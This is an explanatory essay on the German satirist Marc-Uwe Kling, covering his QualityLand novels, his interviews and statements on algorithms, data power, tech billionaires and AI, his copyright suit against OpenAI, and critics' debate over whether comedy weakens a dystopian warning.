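# Marc-Uwe Kling's interviews in German media on AI, algorithms and data power

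## Who is Marc-Uwe Kling, and where has he spoken about QualityLand?

Marc-Uwe Kling (born 1982) is a German author, songwriter and performer of Kabarett, the German tradition of political stage comedy. His novels *QualityLand* (2017) and *QualityLand 2.0* (2020) take place in a country where algorithms and a few large companies organise work, shopping, love and much of politics. Outside his fiction, Kling was calling on people in 2026 to leave the big digital companies one service at a time, and in August of that year he joined a lawsuit against OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT.

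Kling studied philosophy and drama at the Freie Universität Berlin and has appeared on Berlin stages since 2003. In 2004 he founded the Lesedüne, a regular evening where authors read their own work aloud. He also competed in poetry slams, where writers perform their texts and the audience, or a jury drawn from it, picks the winner. He won the German-language individual title in 2006 and 2007. In March 2007 he also won the Kabarett prize of the town of Rottweil. Tischer (2007), in *Ein Slammer gewinnt Kabarett-Preis in Rottweil*, presented this as a slam poet's victory and called the trophy, a gilded Rottweiler, hideous kitsch.

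Kling became famous for his stories about a talking communist kangaroo who shares a flat in Berlin with a hobby artist and argues with him about everything. He wrote and presented them as a weekly series, *Neues vom Känguru* ("News from the Kangaroo"), for Fritz, a radio station in Potsdam. The series won the comedy category of the German Radio Prize in 2010. Kangaroo books came out in 2009, 2011, 2014 and 2018, followed by two feature films, the second of which (2022) Kling directed. There is now a further volume, *Die Känguru-Rebellion*.

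The hobby artist in these stories, Marc-Uwe, shares Kling's first name, profession and city, and Kling voices him in the audiobooks. He is still a character, and his opinions are no better evidence of Kling's views than the kangaroo's are.

Ullstein published *QualityLand* in 2017 in "light" and "dark" editions, which have different inserts between the same chapters. The live audiobook went platinum, and the novel won the Deutscher Science Fiction Preis, a German science fiction award, in 2018. The sequel, subtitled *Kikis Geheimnis* ("Kiki's Secret"), appeared in 2020, and a graphic novel drawn by Zachary Tallent came out in two parts, in 2020 and 2023. Kling received the Jonathan Swift Prize in 2021. The best sales figure comes from *Marc-Uwe Kling*, an undated author page from his American publisher, Hachette Book Group, which lists more than half a million copies sold internationally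 and months on the German bestseller lists. *A portrait*, on Kling's own website, lists translations into twenty-four languages. HBO announced a series with the American director Mike Judge in March 2019, but the only status reports are undated and disagree. Kling's site places the adaptation at the planning stage, while Hachette's lists it as in production, and neither gives a broadcast date.

Some of Kling's other books also have links to technology. In the picture book *Der Tag, an dem die Oma das Internet kaputt gemacht hat* (2018), a grandmother breaks the internet for the whole world and, according to the publisher's copy, family life becomes rather cosy. The thriller *Views*, published in English in May 2026, begins with a violent video of a missing sixteen-year-old that goes viral; Novels Alive's *4-STAR REVIEW* (2026) describes the video as rooted in deception. *Das NEINhorn* (2019),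 a picture book about a unicorn that says no to everything, is at the centre of the suit against OpenAI.

### The story of the two novels

QualityLand advertises itself as the best of all countries. Software calculates a level for each citizen that determines their career prospects and social privileges. TheShop, the dominant online retailer, delivers goods before people order them, because its algorithm predicts what they want. It sends Peter Jobless (Peter Arbeitsloser in German), who scraps machines for a living, a pink dolphin-shaped vibrator. Peter is sure that he does not want it, but to return it he has to prove that the algorithm made a mistake, and the whole country is run on the assumption that the algorithm is right.

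A woman named Kiki leads Peter to an old man who explains the system to him, and Peter takes his case to the public. In *Die dystopische Heiterkeit von Marc-Uwe Klings multimedialem QualityLand*, the literary scholar Rassidakis (2024) judges that he achieves little, and Peter is soon using the system's services again. His companions are defective machines, among them a drone with a fear of flying and an electronic poet with writer's block. Meanwhile, an android named John of Us runs for president. He feels obliged to use his superhuman abilities for the common good, which in Rassidakis's reading makes him easily the most suitable candidate.

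In *QualityLand 2.0*, every month is the hottest on record, the drones are behaving oddly, a trillionaire wants to be president and a third world war has become an issue. Peter now works as a therapist for machines, treating household appliances with relationship problems. Kiki investigates her own past and has to deal with a remote-controlled killer.

### The concepts behind the satire

A recommendation algorithm is software that uses data about a person to estimate what they will want. It typically compares a record of their purchases, clicks or viewing time with other people's records, scores every available item and puts the highest-scoring items at the top of the screen. Kling's TheShop leaves out the next step, in which the customer looks at the suggestion and decides.

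A filter bubble forms when such software selects news and opinions, and people end up seeing mostly what confirms their views. The media scholar Roberto Simanowski, whom Geyer interviews in *Echt jetzt?*, points out that newspaper readers also used to limit what they saw, by buying the paper closest to their politics. But editors kept newspapers from becoming too one-sided, and in his view the algorithms don't guard against that.

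The American scholar Shoshana Zuboff uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for businesses that collect data about people's behaviour to predict and influence it, and make their money from the predictions. Simanowski stresses how pleasant this feels to users, since the platforms watch them to fulfil their wishes, not to discipline them. *QualityLand* cannot be a satirical version of Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, which came out after the first novel, in German in 2018 and in English in 2019. She had, however, used the phrase in articles before then.

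The concepts still fit the novel closely. Rassidakis observes that QualityLand needs no censor because its citizens, who each receive only personalized news, advertising and products, cannot form their own opinions, and that they give up their privacy without being forced. She finds this new and disturbing compared with Orwell's *1984* or with Huxley's *Brave New World*, where a drug and genetic manipulation keep the population content. This is a critic's reading of a novel, so we have to turn to Kling's interviews to find out whether he sees real companies the same way.

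### Interviews, readings and statements

The public record is patchy, and much of what looks like Kling talking about technology is something else. By far the clearest item is *Marc-Uwe Kling über Digitalkonzerne* (Gupta, 2026), a question-and-answer interview in which Kling speaks for himself, published by the Berlin daily taz on 30 June 2026. The occasion was Digital Independence Day, a monthly date on which participants replace one service from a powerful digital company with an alternative. The novels did not prompt the interview, and taz introduces Kling as the author of the Kangaroo books. The interview appeared almost nine years after the first *QualityLand*, so it is good evidence of his opinions in 2026 but only weak evidence of what he had in mind when he wrote the novel.

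Seven weeks later, on 19 August 2026, the Hamburg publisher Carlsen announced that it was suing OpenAI together with Kling and the illustrator Astrid Henn for allegedly infringing their copyright in *Das NEINhorn*. Carlsen's press release quotes both Kling and Henn, and the public broadcaster's news site reproduced the quotations in ZDFheute's *Rechte verletzt? "NEINhorn"-Verlag Carlsen klagt gegen OpenAI*. The next day, Weber (2026) reported in *Marc-Uwe Kling und Carlsen Verlag verklagen OpenAI wegen Urheberrechtsverletzung* that the plaintiffs had gone to the regional court in Munich and were suing OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The release gives Kling's own words, but he was speaking as a plaintiff in a text published by his co-plaintiff, without a journalist to ask follow-up questions.

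There is less material from the years when the novels came out. Elisabeth von Thadden wrote about Kling in the weekly Die Zeit on 7 November 2017, under the headline "Bitte bewerten Sie mich jetzt" ("Please rate me now"). It is unclear from the headline alone whether this is a remark by Kling, a line from the novel or the newspaper's own joke about a country obsessed with ratings. Karim Saab's article in the Märkische Allgemeine, a regional daily in Potsdam, dates from 2019 or earlier and concerns Kling's success and the Potsdam reading stage he helps to run. Its headline is about the bestselling author keeping his feet on the ground. Both articles are known by title only, as is Der Spiegel's report of 12 March 2019 on the planned HBO series. An interview with the magazine Focus dates from November 2008, long before QualityLand.

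The Technische Informationsbibliothek (TIB) in Hanover, a research library with a large video archive, holds two recorded readings, TIB's *QualityLand* and TIB's *Lesung*, the second from the sequel. The words Kling reads are the narrator's or a character's, but he may also have talked between the chapters or taken questions afterwards. The catalogue labels parts of the second recording "Meeting/Interview" and attaches keywords such as "Algorithm", "Prediction" and "Machine learning". These labels don't prove that Kling answered questions, especially since the keywords also include "Velocity", "Musical ensemble" and "Drag (physics)".

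Kling is also a guest in a video from the show Fun Facts, *Dieser Konzern hat uns alle getäuscht* ("This company has deceived us all"). The title is an accusation against a corporation it doesn't name, and the wording may well be the programme makers' rather than his. On Kling's website, most of the text about *QualityLand* is publisher's copy, but one paragraph quotes him directly, explaining the two editions. The project also included a video press conference in 2017, which belongs with the performances.

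The list excludes some material, including a podcast from the bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. The podcast plays an extract from *QualityLand* to explain social scoring, the practice of rating citizens by their data. Jöran Muuß-Merholz introduces the extract, which comes from the travel guide inside the novel, so it is fiction and not a statement by Kling.

| Date | Outlet | Author or interviewer | Kind of source | Kling's own voice |
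|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | Focus | not named | interview, before QualityLand | title only |
| 2017 | QualityLand project | none | video press conference | performance |
| 7 November 2017 | Die Zeit | Elisabeth von Thadden | newspaper article | title only |
| 12 March 2019 | Der Spiegel | not named | news report on the HBO plan | title only |
| 2019 or earlier | Märkische Allgemeine | Karim Saab | newspaper article | title only |
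| 30 June 2026 | taz | Gupta | interview | yes, in answers to questions |
| 19 August 2026 | ZDFheute | KNA news agency | news report | yes, in a press release |
| 20 August 2026 | taz | Weber | news report on the lawsuit | not an interview |
| undated | Marc-Uwe Kling's website | none | note on the two editions | yes, in a written quotation |
| undated | TIB | none | recorded reading, first novel | performance; answers unconfirmed |
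| undated | TIB | none | recorded reading, second novel | performance; answers unconfirmed |
| undated | Fun Facts | not named | video with Kling as guest | title only |

No interview about the novels has turned up from Deutschlandfunk, ARD, the Süddeutsche Zeitung or the news agency dpa, and none from any outlet in 2020, when the second volume came out and Kling would normally have been promoting it. He spent months on the bestseller lists, so such interviews probably exist in broadcast archives and behind newspaper paywalls. In some of them, Kling may explain what he thought in 2017 or 2020 of the companies he was making fun of, which is missing from the interviews found so far.

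## What has Kling said about algorithms, data, monopolies, automation and AI?

The nearest thing to an explanation from the years of the two novels is a conversation at a book fair in Taiwan. Kling discussed *QualityLand* there with the journalist and author Yu Li Lin on 13 February 2019, according to the programme of the Goethe-Institut (2019), the German cultural institute. *“German Stories” at the 2019 Taipei International Book Exhibition* (Küveler, 2019) reports the conversation in English and mostly in paraphrase, so it gives Kling's arguments but few of his own words. His other statements on technology probably date from late 2024 or after. We have no interview from 2017 or 2020 to compare, so we can only follow changes in his views from 2019 onwards.

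### Ratings and recommendations

In Taipei Kling talked mainly about ratings. He argued that a system like the one in his novel puts people in a virtual prison that soon turns out to be real. For example, if other people in your area have failed to repay their loans, you won't get one, or will at least find it harder than someone from an area the system rates more highly. The system judges you by how your group has behaved rather than by your own finances. The prison image makes more sense when one considers that, without the loan, it is harder to move to a better area, and the old address keeps counting against the applicant.

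We found no statement by Kling specifically about shopping recommendations, but his fiction covers them. There, the parcel from TheShop rests on the same kind of reasoning as the refused loan. *Questions & Answers*, promotional copy on Marc-Uwe Kling's website, calls the service "Super practical!". TheShop infers from Peter Jobless's profile that he wants the dolphin vibrator, and delivers it. When Peter tries to return it, TheShop refuses because he wants it according to his profile, and the profile counts as correct.

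Any system that predicts what people want will sometimes be wrong, but TheShop is at fault because it uses Peter's profile to judge whether that profile is right, so nothing he does can count as evidence of a mistake.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a shop sends one parcel to each of 10 million customers and guesses right 99% of the time. The other 100,000 people get something they don't want. If they all complain, and one in every thousand of the 9.9 million others also complains, out of mischief or after a change of mind, there are 9,900 more complaints, and about 91% of the people complaining are right. A clerk who turns them all away because the system is 99% accurate is using the wrong percentage, since that figure covers all customers and satisfied customers mostly don't complain. If Kling is right about groups, the errors will fall mostly on people who differ from their neighbours.

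Kling came closest to discussing personalised news when he explained the two editions of the first novel. He said in Taipei that the light edition has the "Silicon Valley perspective", in which technology can solve every problem, while the dark one has the perspective of Donald Trump and Fox News, in which everything is a disaster and other people are always to blame. Rassidakis notes that some characters in the novel believe conspiracy theories and are hostile to foreigners, and that nobody around them ever questions their views. QualityLand's citizens can also get a "personal digital friend" who has exactly their own tastes and opinions and laughs at all their jokes.

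The evidence that personalised feeds seal people in bubbles, as they do in the novel, is rather weak. Rassidakis cites *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* by Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), which examined the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans and found mixed results. Using social media and search engines was associated with greater ideological distance between readers, but also with more exposure to the side a reader liked less, and most people got most of their news by going directly to their favourite mainstream sites. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu, Savas and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 9,000 people balanced or slanted recommendations on a video site modelled on YouTube and found little effect on their political opinions, at least in the short term. There is better evidence that a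 platform's choice of algorithm can push its users in one direction, which is closer to what Kling has complained about more recently. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026) report a seven-week experiment from 2023 in which users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions, though they did not become measurably more hostile to the other side.

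### The collection of data

In Taipei, Kling used the loan example to argue that "data must be protected so that we can be free". People who share their data freely often say they have nothing to hide. Kling called this a fallacy, because they think only of what the data might reveal about them. The real danger, in his view, is that a machine assigns them to a group and draws conclusions about them from it, so that they suffer for things they never did.

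This is a better argument than the usual one about embarrassing secrets. But if the harm comes from the data a system has on people like you, keeping your own data to yourself doesn't help much, because the system can use your neighbours' data instead. Someone who refuses to share anything may even do worse, since the system then has only the neighbours' data to go on.

A defender of ratings could argue that lenders need more data. Banks judged applicants by their occupation or address long before digital profiles existed, and a bank that can see a person's own payment record has less reason to consider the street they live in. This is a fair argument for loans, where the record bears directly on whether someone will repay. It is weaker where a company has to guess at something it can't observe, such as what Peter wants. TheShop could still interpret more data about Peter only by comparing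 him with other people, and it would still need to believe him when he said no.

No quotation has turned up in which Kling uses the term "surveillance capitalism". His argument in Taipei also differs slightly from Zuboff's. She worries that the predictions work, whereas the loan applicant in Kling's example is harmed by a prediction that may be quite wrong about him.

The fiction covers more of Zuboff's themes. QualityLand's citizens have drones that constantly film them "for their own safety", and in the second novel an algorithm offers to keep their diaries for them. Only people with a high enough level can get rid of unwelcome traces. Rassidakis describes how this turns the right to be forgotten into a privilege that lets them have media reports of their misdeeds deleted. In the European Union, everyone has the right to have personal data erased, at least in law and with exceptions.

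### The power of the companies

On stage in Taipei, Kling told a story about climbing Elephant Mountain, which has a fine view of the city in good weather, on a cloudy day. He thought somebody should develop an app called ClearSky that would remove the clouds at the push of a button, if only on a phone screen. But then the developer would charge for it and make the view available remotely, and everybody would look at it from home instead of climbing the mountain. Kling was joking, but he was speaking as himself, and the story suggests that he sees nothing wrong with such an app until somebody in the industry has to make money from it.

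Kling was much more direct in a later interview with the Redaktionsnetzwerk Deutschland, a news service that supplies German regional papers. This account relies on an undated English summary, osna.fm's *Author Marc-Uwe Kling Speaks Out*, which paraphrases him, so the wording is not his. It refers to recent alliances between American technology figures and Donald Trump, so the interview probably took place in late 2024 at the earliest. According to the summary, Kling mainly argued that technology billionaires' control of mass media threatens democracy, that Elon Musk's platform X contributes to polarisation, and that the alliances with Trump are a particular problem for Europe. He was also worried about what the billionaires are doing to the environment.

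Kling proposed what he called a "plus-one strategy" rather than a boycott of X or Amazon. Public bodies such as universities, government agencies and broadcasters would add a presence elsewhere, for instance in the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media services whose users can follow one another across sites. Starting with institutions is sensible because people who depend on X for announcements from their city or university can't easily leave it. A second channel would let them leave without missing those announcements.

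By June 2026 Kling was asking individuals for more than this. In his interview with Gupta, he listed the services for which people depend on large digital companies every day (search engine, browser, payments, email, streaming, messenger) and said that the thought of it gets really creepy. He wants everyone to use Digital Independence Day, the first Sunday of each month, to switch together to a provider that takes data protection and democracy more seriously. His advice had moved from adding an alternative to replacing the original, although the two proposals have different audiences and he may well hold both.

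Switching "together" matters because, although one person can change browsers alone, a messenger is useless until their friends have it too, and a common date makes it easier to bring them along. It also partly addresses the difficulty in Kling's own argument about data, since a person who leaves alone is still surrounded by people who have stayed. It is unclear whether enough people will take part, and Kling himself called the day "at least an attempt". He may also want governments to break up the companies or regulate them more strictly, but no such statement has turned up.

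Corporations already dominate society in Kling's fiction. *Station 4 Qualityland*, a teaching text from RPZ Heilsbronn, a Protestant centre for religious education in Bavaria, recounts that the country's founders first meant to call it Equality Land. They chose quality of life over equality, and the inhabitants, who all depend on the corporations, now have very unequal shares of it. The second novel, from 2020, features a trillionaire with presidential ambitions, some years before Kling's reported complaint about billionaires and Trump. He has since made a comic album with the illustrator Bernd Kissel that makes fun of Musk and Jeff Bezos, under their real names, and their plans for Mars. According to osna.fm, Kling said that the real projects had directly inspired it.

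### The replacement of human work

No statement has turned up, from any year, in which Kling speaks for himself about automation and jobs. He did make a six-minute performance on the subject, the video press conference of 2017. For the first two minutes the camera stays on Kling as he answers questions. Then it turns to the journalists, who are household appliances and robots. Rassidakis takes this as a demonstration that people are replaceable, and adds that viewers have no reason to suspect anything before the camera turns. It is a good gag about automation, but we can't learn from it how many jobs Kling expected to disappear, or how soon.

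In *QualityLand*, surnames come from a parent's occupation, so Peter is called Jobless even though he has work. He makes his living from the machines that have taken over so much, first by scrapping them and later by treating them. The fiction does show contempt for people the economy no longer needs. One news item, interrupted by advertising slogans, is about a "useless" man who ran amok because his beloved new car was no longer outside his house.

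American figures for late 2026 give little support to the claim that automation makes workers superfluous. HRD America (2026), in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, put unemployment at 4.0% in November, although hiring had stalled. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, published by Fortune (2026), reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million payroll jobs. The bank does see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Its count has weaknesses, since companies may have their own reasons for blaming AI or not mentioning it, and it leaves out people whom companies would once have hired but now don't. Still, the figures show pressure on particular occupations rather than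 mass unemployment. Thomas Ramge, a guest on the bpb podcast about the novels, understated the change when he said that AI had had its ups and downs since the 1950s and that the present surge was nothing fundamentally new.

### AI, and the android who runs for president

The only general statement on AI by Kling found so far is in his interview with the Redaktionsnetzwerk Deutschland, several years after the novels. According to osna.fm's summary, he was worried about the fast-moving competition over AI and thought that the ambitions of certain billionaires could put the future of humanity at risk. His reason concerns the people who own the technology. The summary includes no remedy specific to AI and nothing about machines developing their own aims or escaping control, which many others give as the reason for the same fear.

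His lawsuit against OpenAI is about copyright and may have nothing to do with that fear. Both complaints appear in advertising for the Digital Independence Day campaign. di.day's *more alternatives* recommends other chatbots to people who want their data in better hands and don't wish to support "widespread copyright infringement". It also blames the big chatbots for letting the rest of the internet wither, because they answer questions directly instead of sending people to other sites, as a search engine would. This is campaign copy, and it would be wrong to quote it as Kling's opinion.

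No interview with Kling about his thriller *Views* has turned up, although the book appeared in German in 2024, well after ChatGPT. The publisher's summary, which Schweitzer Online reproduces, covers only the plot, in which the viral video brings violent demonstrators onto the streets of German cities and a far-right group gains recruits while the police are still looking for the perpetrators.

In *QualityLand*, a machine called John of Us comes to power by winning a democratic election, whereas machines in science fiction usually seize it by force. He is assassinated shortly afterwards, before he can carry out any of his programme. The end of the second novel suggests that he lives on in the network as a bodiless intelligence. By then he has followers who revere him as the "E-ssias" and tell one another to trust in his guidance.

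Rassidakis thinks the novels favour John. The human politicians are incompetent, vain and corrupt. John's rival Conrad Koch, in whom she recognises Trump, concedes in one debate that John may have the better arguments but still insists on being right. She argues that making John and his campaign manager Aisha the likeable characters suggests to readers that humanity would be better off if an intelligent machine, rather than a god or a human being, directed its fate. She also argues that once John has taken over the network, machines have absolute control over people, and that such a powerful intelligence would not even need propaganda to stay in charge.

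Kling's own words support only part of this. He plainly distrusts the people who hold power over technology, and his reported remarks about billionaires and Trump would fit a novel in which the android is the best candidate. But someone can prefer John to Koch without wanting a machine to govern, and Kling's remarks in Taipei suggest that he doesn't want one to. There he described the danger as a machine deciding where people belong without consulting them or considering their actual circumstances. John means well, but TheShop presumably also believes that it is giving Peter what he wants. As president, John would at least have had to face the voters again, whereas as a bodiless intelligence in the network he has no term of office. A citizen he misjudged would be in much the same position as Peter with his parcel.

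## Why did Kling write a comedy instead of a grim dystopia?

A dystopia is a fictional society worse than ours, and authors usually write one to warn about something already under way. The famous ones contain few jokes. Kling calls *QualityLand* a "lustige Dystopie", a funny dystopia, and Rassidakis considers it an exception, above all in German, where such fiction tends to be especially dark. She traces the label to Kling, who used it in his video press conference of 21 September 2017. We found no interview in which he explains why he chose comedy, so we rely on the label, a short note on the two editions and the jokes themselves.

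### The press conference

In this video, the reporters questioning Kling turn out to be household appliances and robots. Rassidakis finds the moment when the camera turns to them funny at first and uncanny on reflection, because viewers have just mistaken machines for people. She compares it with E.T.A. Hoffmann's story *Der Sandmann* (1816), in which respectable citizens become so afraid of falling in love with an automaton that they want their fiancées to sing and dance a little out of time, and to yawn a lot. She notes that websites now require similar proof from their customers that they are human.

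The label is weak evidence of Kling's reasons, even though he gives it on camera and under his own name, because he is playing an author at a press conference. The questions come from household appliances, so presumably he or his team wrote both sides of the conversation. A real interviewer could have asked what was so funny about the book, or whether the jokes were too easy on the companies, and he would have had to answer without preparation. The label also describes the book without explaining why he wrote it that way. It appears again on the cover of the sequel as a recommendation from TheShop, so by then it had become part of the joke.

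Habit and the market may explain much of the choice. Kling had been on comedy stages for fourteen years when the novel came out, and the publisher promised readers a book as funny as the Kangaroo trilogy. A bleak novel would have surprised most of the people who bought it. He also argues through jokes in his own voice, as he did in Taipei with the app that removes clouds. He can write without comedy, though. The publisher advertises the English audiobook of *Views* (2026) as a "compulsive thriller" and compares it to the television series *Black Mirror* and the crime novels of Stieg Larsson. But the German original appeared seven years after *QualityLand*, so it is weak evidence of what he wanted to write in 2017.

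### How the jokes work

Rassidakis relies mainly on the incongruity theory of humour, the idea that people laugh when things don't fit together or when an expectation fails. One of her examples is TouchKiss, QualityLand's version of cashless payment, in which customers kiss the screen of their device. An advertisement says the kiss is also good for their bond with the device. At the theatre, a Hitler android holds out its lips for people to pay for tickets to *Hitler, das Musical*. Later, Peter kisses his girlfriend and feels that he has just paid for something. Kling changes one detail of a habit most readers already have, then follows the consequences until they spoil something that matters, in this case a kiss between partners.

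The light and dark editions apply the same method to the book itself. Kling explains on his website that because the novel deals so much with "personalization and its absurdities", he had the idea early on of personalising the novel too. The editions differ only in their inserts, which are recommendations, news items and advertisements. A link at the end leads to the other edition's inserts, so nobody has to buy the book twice.

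Kling exaggerates the personalised feed. Rassidakis takes his point to be that whether people see the world as cheerful or gloomy depends partly on their newsfeed. Kling's version is milder than a social media feed, because his readers choose their own cover and can afterwards look up everything they missed. The word "absurdities" may be the best clue to why he wrote a comedy, since it suggests that he found personalisation ridiculous in itself and so didn't have to add humour to a serious subject.

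The service "Bücher für dich" ("Books for you") rewrites classic novels to suit each customer. Its versions include a much more sexually explicit *Pride and Prejudice* and Kafka's *The Trial* as a straightforward thriller with no open questions at the end. Online shops already recommended books based on earlier purchases, and Kling imagines them altering the books too. Rassidakis also sees a serious warning here about authors censoring themselves and about demands to clean up older literature, which she connects with "wokeness". The novel's autocorrect service, "easy-p.c.", supports her reading, but the two rewritten classics fit it less well, since one adds sex and the other removes difficulty. Both are changed to suit customers' existing tastes, not because someone took offence on behalf of others. Today a chatbot can produce something close to the simplified Kafka on request, so the joke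 is less of an exaggeration than it was in 2017.

The jacket of *QualityLand 2.0* replaces the usual author note with the claim that Marc-Uwe Kling is the codename of an artificial intelligence created by the Americans, followed by more nonsense in the same vein. This parodies online conspiracy theories, which attribute something ordinary, in this case a prolific Berlin writer, to a secret foreign programme. Rassidakis thinks the joke puts readers in the right mood and signals that the dystopia extends beyond the plot. The joke has acquired a second meaning since Kling went to court against a real American AI company over one of his picture books, although he can't have planned that in 2020.

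### Does laughter weaken a warning?

Critics disagree about how the comedy affects the novel as a warning. In *Transparente Individuen im intransparenten System*, a chapter on privacy and digitalisation in the first *QualityLand*, Jakob Kelsch (2019) concludes that the book is a warning despite its satirical exaggeration and rather one-sided dystopian view. Rassidakis quotes this sentence and infers from the word "despite" that Kelsch thinks both the comedy and the dystopian form could weaken the warning. One preposition is weak evidence for that, and he may have meant only that readers shouldn't take every detail literally.

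Comedy could weaken Kling's warning, a worry that deserves an answer even if Kelsch doesn't share it. A warning works only on people who feel that it concerns them, whereas comedy needs some emotional distance. Rassidakis cites the scholar Monika Socha, who says writers can create this distance by exaggerating, leaving out causes and horrible consequences, or moving events to a remote time or place. Kling exaggerates constantly and sets his story in the future. Karlheinz Stierle, another theorist she cites, adds that people who are alarmed to recognise themselves in a comic figure have all the more reason to laugh off the resemblance as a mere game. If so, a reader could enjoy the story of Peter's parcel and go on shopping as before.

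Rassidakis agrees that the comedy creates distance, but she thinks Kling then takes it away. QualityLand seems far off, so readers laugh at it and feel safe. But the slogans and travel-guide entries address them directly, as if they were customers or visitors. The video and the jacket extend the fiction outside the novel, and most of the gadgets are only a step beyond existing apps. Eventually something in the readers' own day reminds them of QualityLand, and the life they thought was normal begins to seem uncanny. On this account, Kling needs readers to feel safe before he can unsettle them, and Rassidakis concludes that the novels are effective because of their cheerfulness.

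Some of Rassidakis's own observations count against this. The state in Orwell's *1984* controls language to control thought, while the government in *QualityLand* renames the country during an economic crisis because the new name looks good after "made in". The country also praises itself in ungrammatical superlatives. Rassidakis writes that this is so exaggerated that it seems more ridiculous than threatening. She also finds that the machines' human weaknesses, such as the drone's fear of flying, make living with them look harmless or even hopeful. In both cases the comedy creates distance, and it is hard to see where Kling removes it.

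Her argument is much stronger for jokes that stay close to the facts. In the second novel, a character named Sandra is annoyed by climate change, which she thinks came out of nowhere. She believes people would surely have reacted in time if only somebody had warned them. Readers can hardly laugh at this with detachment, because they have been hearing those warnings for decades. The joke also weakens the case for a grim tone, since many people ignored scientists' serious warnings about the climate.

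Socha also says that this kind of comedy works only if people already find its subject frightening, which points to a different limit. Kirkus Reviews, an American book review magazine quoted on Kling's website, similarly praises the novel by saying that the more trouble readers think we are in, the more they will enjoy it. The novel can succeed as satire on those terms, but it is less effective as a warning, which ought to reach people who aren't worried yet. The jokes may still help indirectly if worried readers pass the book on to friends who would never read a treatise on data protection.

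Joscha Klüppel used Kling's label in the title of a 2022 chapter that treats the "funny dystopia" as social and political commentary. Rassidakis cites his suggestion that a pink dolphin vibrator is such a silly emblem of resistance that it makes the resistance itself look ironic, and his argument that Peter's later rise in society confirms the power of the system. Neither point settles whether laughter weakens a warning, but both raise the question of what readers should do once they have understood it, since Peter's example isn't encouraging. Rassidakis finds hope in the way Peter and Kiki live with their broken machines, but she admits that this happy household depends on the system that produced the machines and threw them away.

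All three scholars interpret texts, and none of them measures an effect on readers. Researchers could test for one by randomly giving readers either of the two editions or a version with the jokes removed, then checking a few months later who had changed their privacy settings or left a platform.

### The novels in political education

Educators have been using the novels. RPZ Heilsbronn's worksheet uses a scene in which Peter has had enough and tells his digital assistant that he has lost his appetite. The assistant is called Nobody because Peter often feels that nobody is there for him. The civic education agency bpb has a podcast series called "Science Fiction trifft auf Realität" ("Science fiction meets reality"). In episodes recorded in 2023, the host Jöran Muuß-Merholz plays extracts from the novels and discusses them with an expert. Kling does not speak for himself in them.

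The extract in bpb's *Künstliche Intelligenz* is a conversation in which the old man explains weak AI, strong AI and superintelligence to Peter. The guest, science journalist Eva Wolfangel, uses it to distinguish a system that can do many different things from a superintelligence that people have reason to fear, since people often confuse the two. She says the first doesn't automatically lead to our downfall. She is amused by the novel's suggestion that an AI might kill itself because it recognises that this is best for humanity. She also mentions the robots that keep up people's friendships on social media so that their owners can go on working, and asks why anyone would want such friendships.

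For bpb's *Social Scoring*, Muuß-Merholz invited the media scholar Michael Seemann, who explains which parts of QualityLand's levels already exist. Nobody in Germany has a single official score, he says, but many companies keep their own. When he was looking for a flat in Berlin, landlords wanted a report from the Schufa, a private credit bureau. The report is voluntary, but applicants without one don't get to see the flat. He also mentions insurers that adjust their rates to data from fitness trackers or sensors in cars, and online shops that may charge iPhone users more. Kling exaggerates by combining all of these into one number.

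Seemann's favourite scene is about dating. While a woman is talking to her boyfriend, who has a low level, the system offers her a better match. She accepts, and it offers to send the boyfriend a message ending the relationship. It then suggests giving him 30 credit points to help him find someone new, which makes her feel a little better. Seemann found this very entertaining and frighteningly realistic, roughly the double reaction Rassidakis describes. But he had been writing about the loss of control over data for thirteen years and hardly needed the warning. He and Muuß-Merholz also discuss "Nosedive", a *Black Mirror* episode about a similar rating system, which works just as well for their discussion. The podcast therefore shows that the novels can start a discussion, but not that Kling's comedy does this better than other fiction.

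Thomas Ramge, a non-fiction author who researches AI and decision-making, is the guest in bpb's *KI und Roboter*. He thinks Kling is excellent at spotting technical trends from which something interesting could develop, and that such scenarios are valuable because they make possible dangers plausible. But he would like a counter-story in which machines give people more power over their lives instead of pestering and manipulating them, and he thinks literature lacks such utopias. He doesn't believe in the dystopia, because people learn. Deepfakes, for instance, he expects to lose their effect quickly once everyone knows not to trust them. This is too optimistic, since people who have learned to distrust videos may also reject genuine ones. Ramge also treats the novel as a forecast, but a satirist who exaggerates existing habits can be right about them even if the future turns out well.

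Leena Simon, a privacy activist at the German digital rights association Digitalcourage, has the opposite complaint. In bpb's *Digitale Überwachung*, she describes a kind of love-hate relationship with *QualityLand*. She would love to have its self-driving cars, which nobody owns and anyone with a flat-rate subscription can call. But she doubts that they can work acceptably, because software has to contain a solution for every situation and moral dilemmas have none. Human drivers haven't solved these dilemmas either. She also sees the advantages of the assistant that people in the novel wear in their ear, but the idea gives her the creeps and she would never use one.

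Simon says that Kling invented nothing and only took existing things a little further, and she sometimes finds the novel too optimistic. She has advised victims of digital violence, and she gives everyday examples, such as a train passenger whose phone camera points straight at her or a relative whose DNA test makes her identifiable too. Some of these people feel paranoid, she says, and those around them call them paranoid, although they aren't entirely wrong to feel watched.

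Muuß-Merholz usually begins by asking his guests whether there is anything in QualityLand that they would like to have. The question would make little sense for *1984*. Simon wants the cars, and Wolfangel, who is bad at remembering names and faces, is drawn to the voice in the ear before she too decides against it. Kling's cheerful advertising makes the services attractive enough for well-informed critics to want them. Huxley did something similar in *Brave New World* with far fewer jokes, so the comedy can't be the only reason for their appeal.
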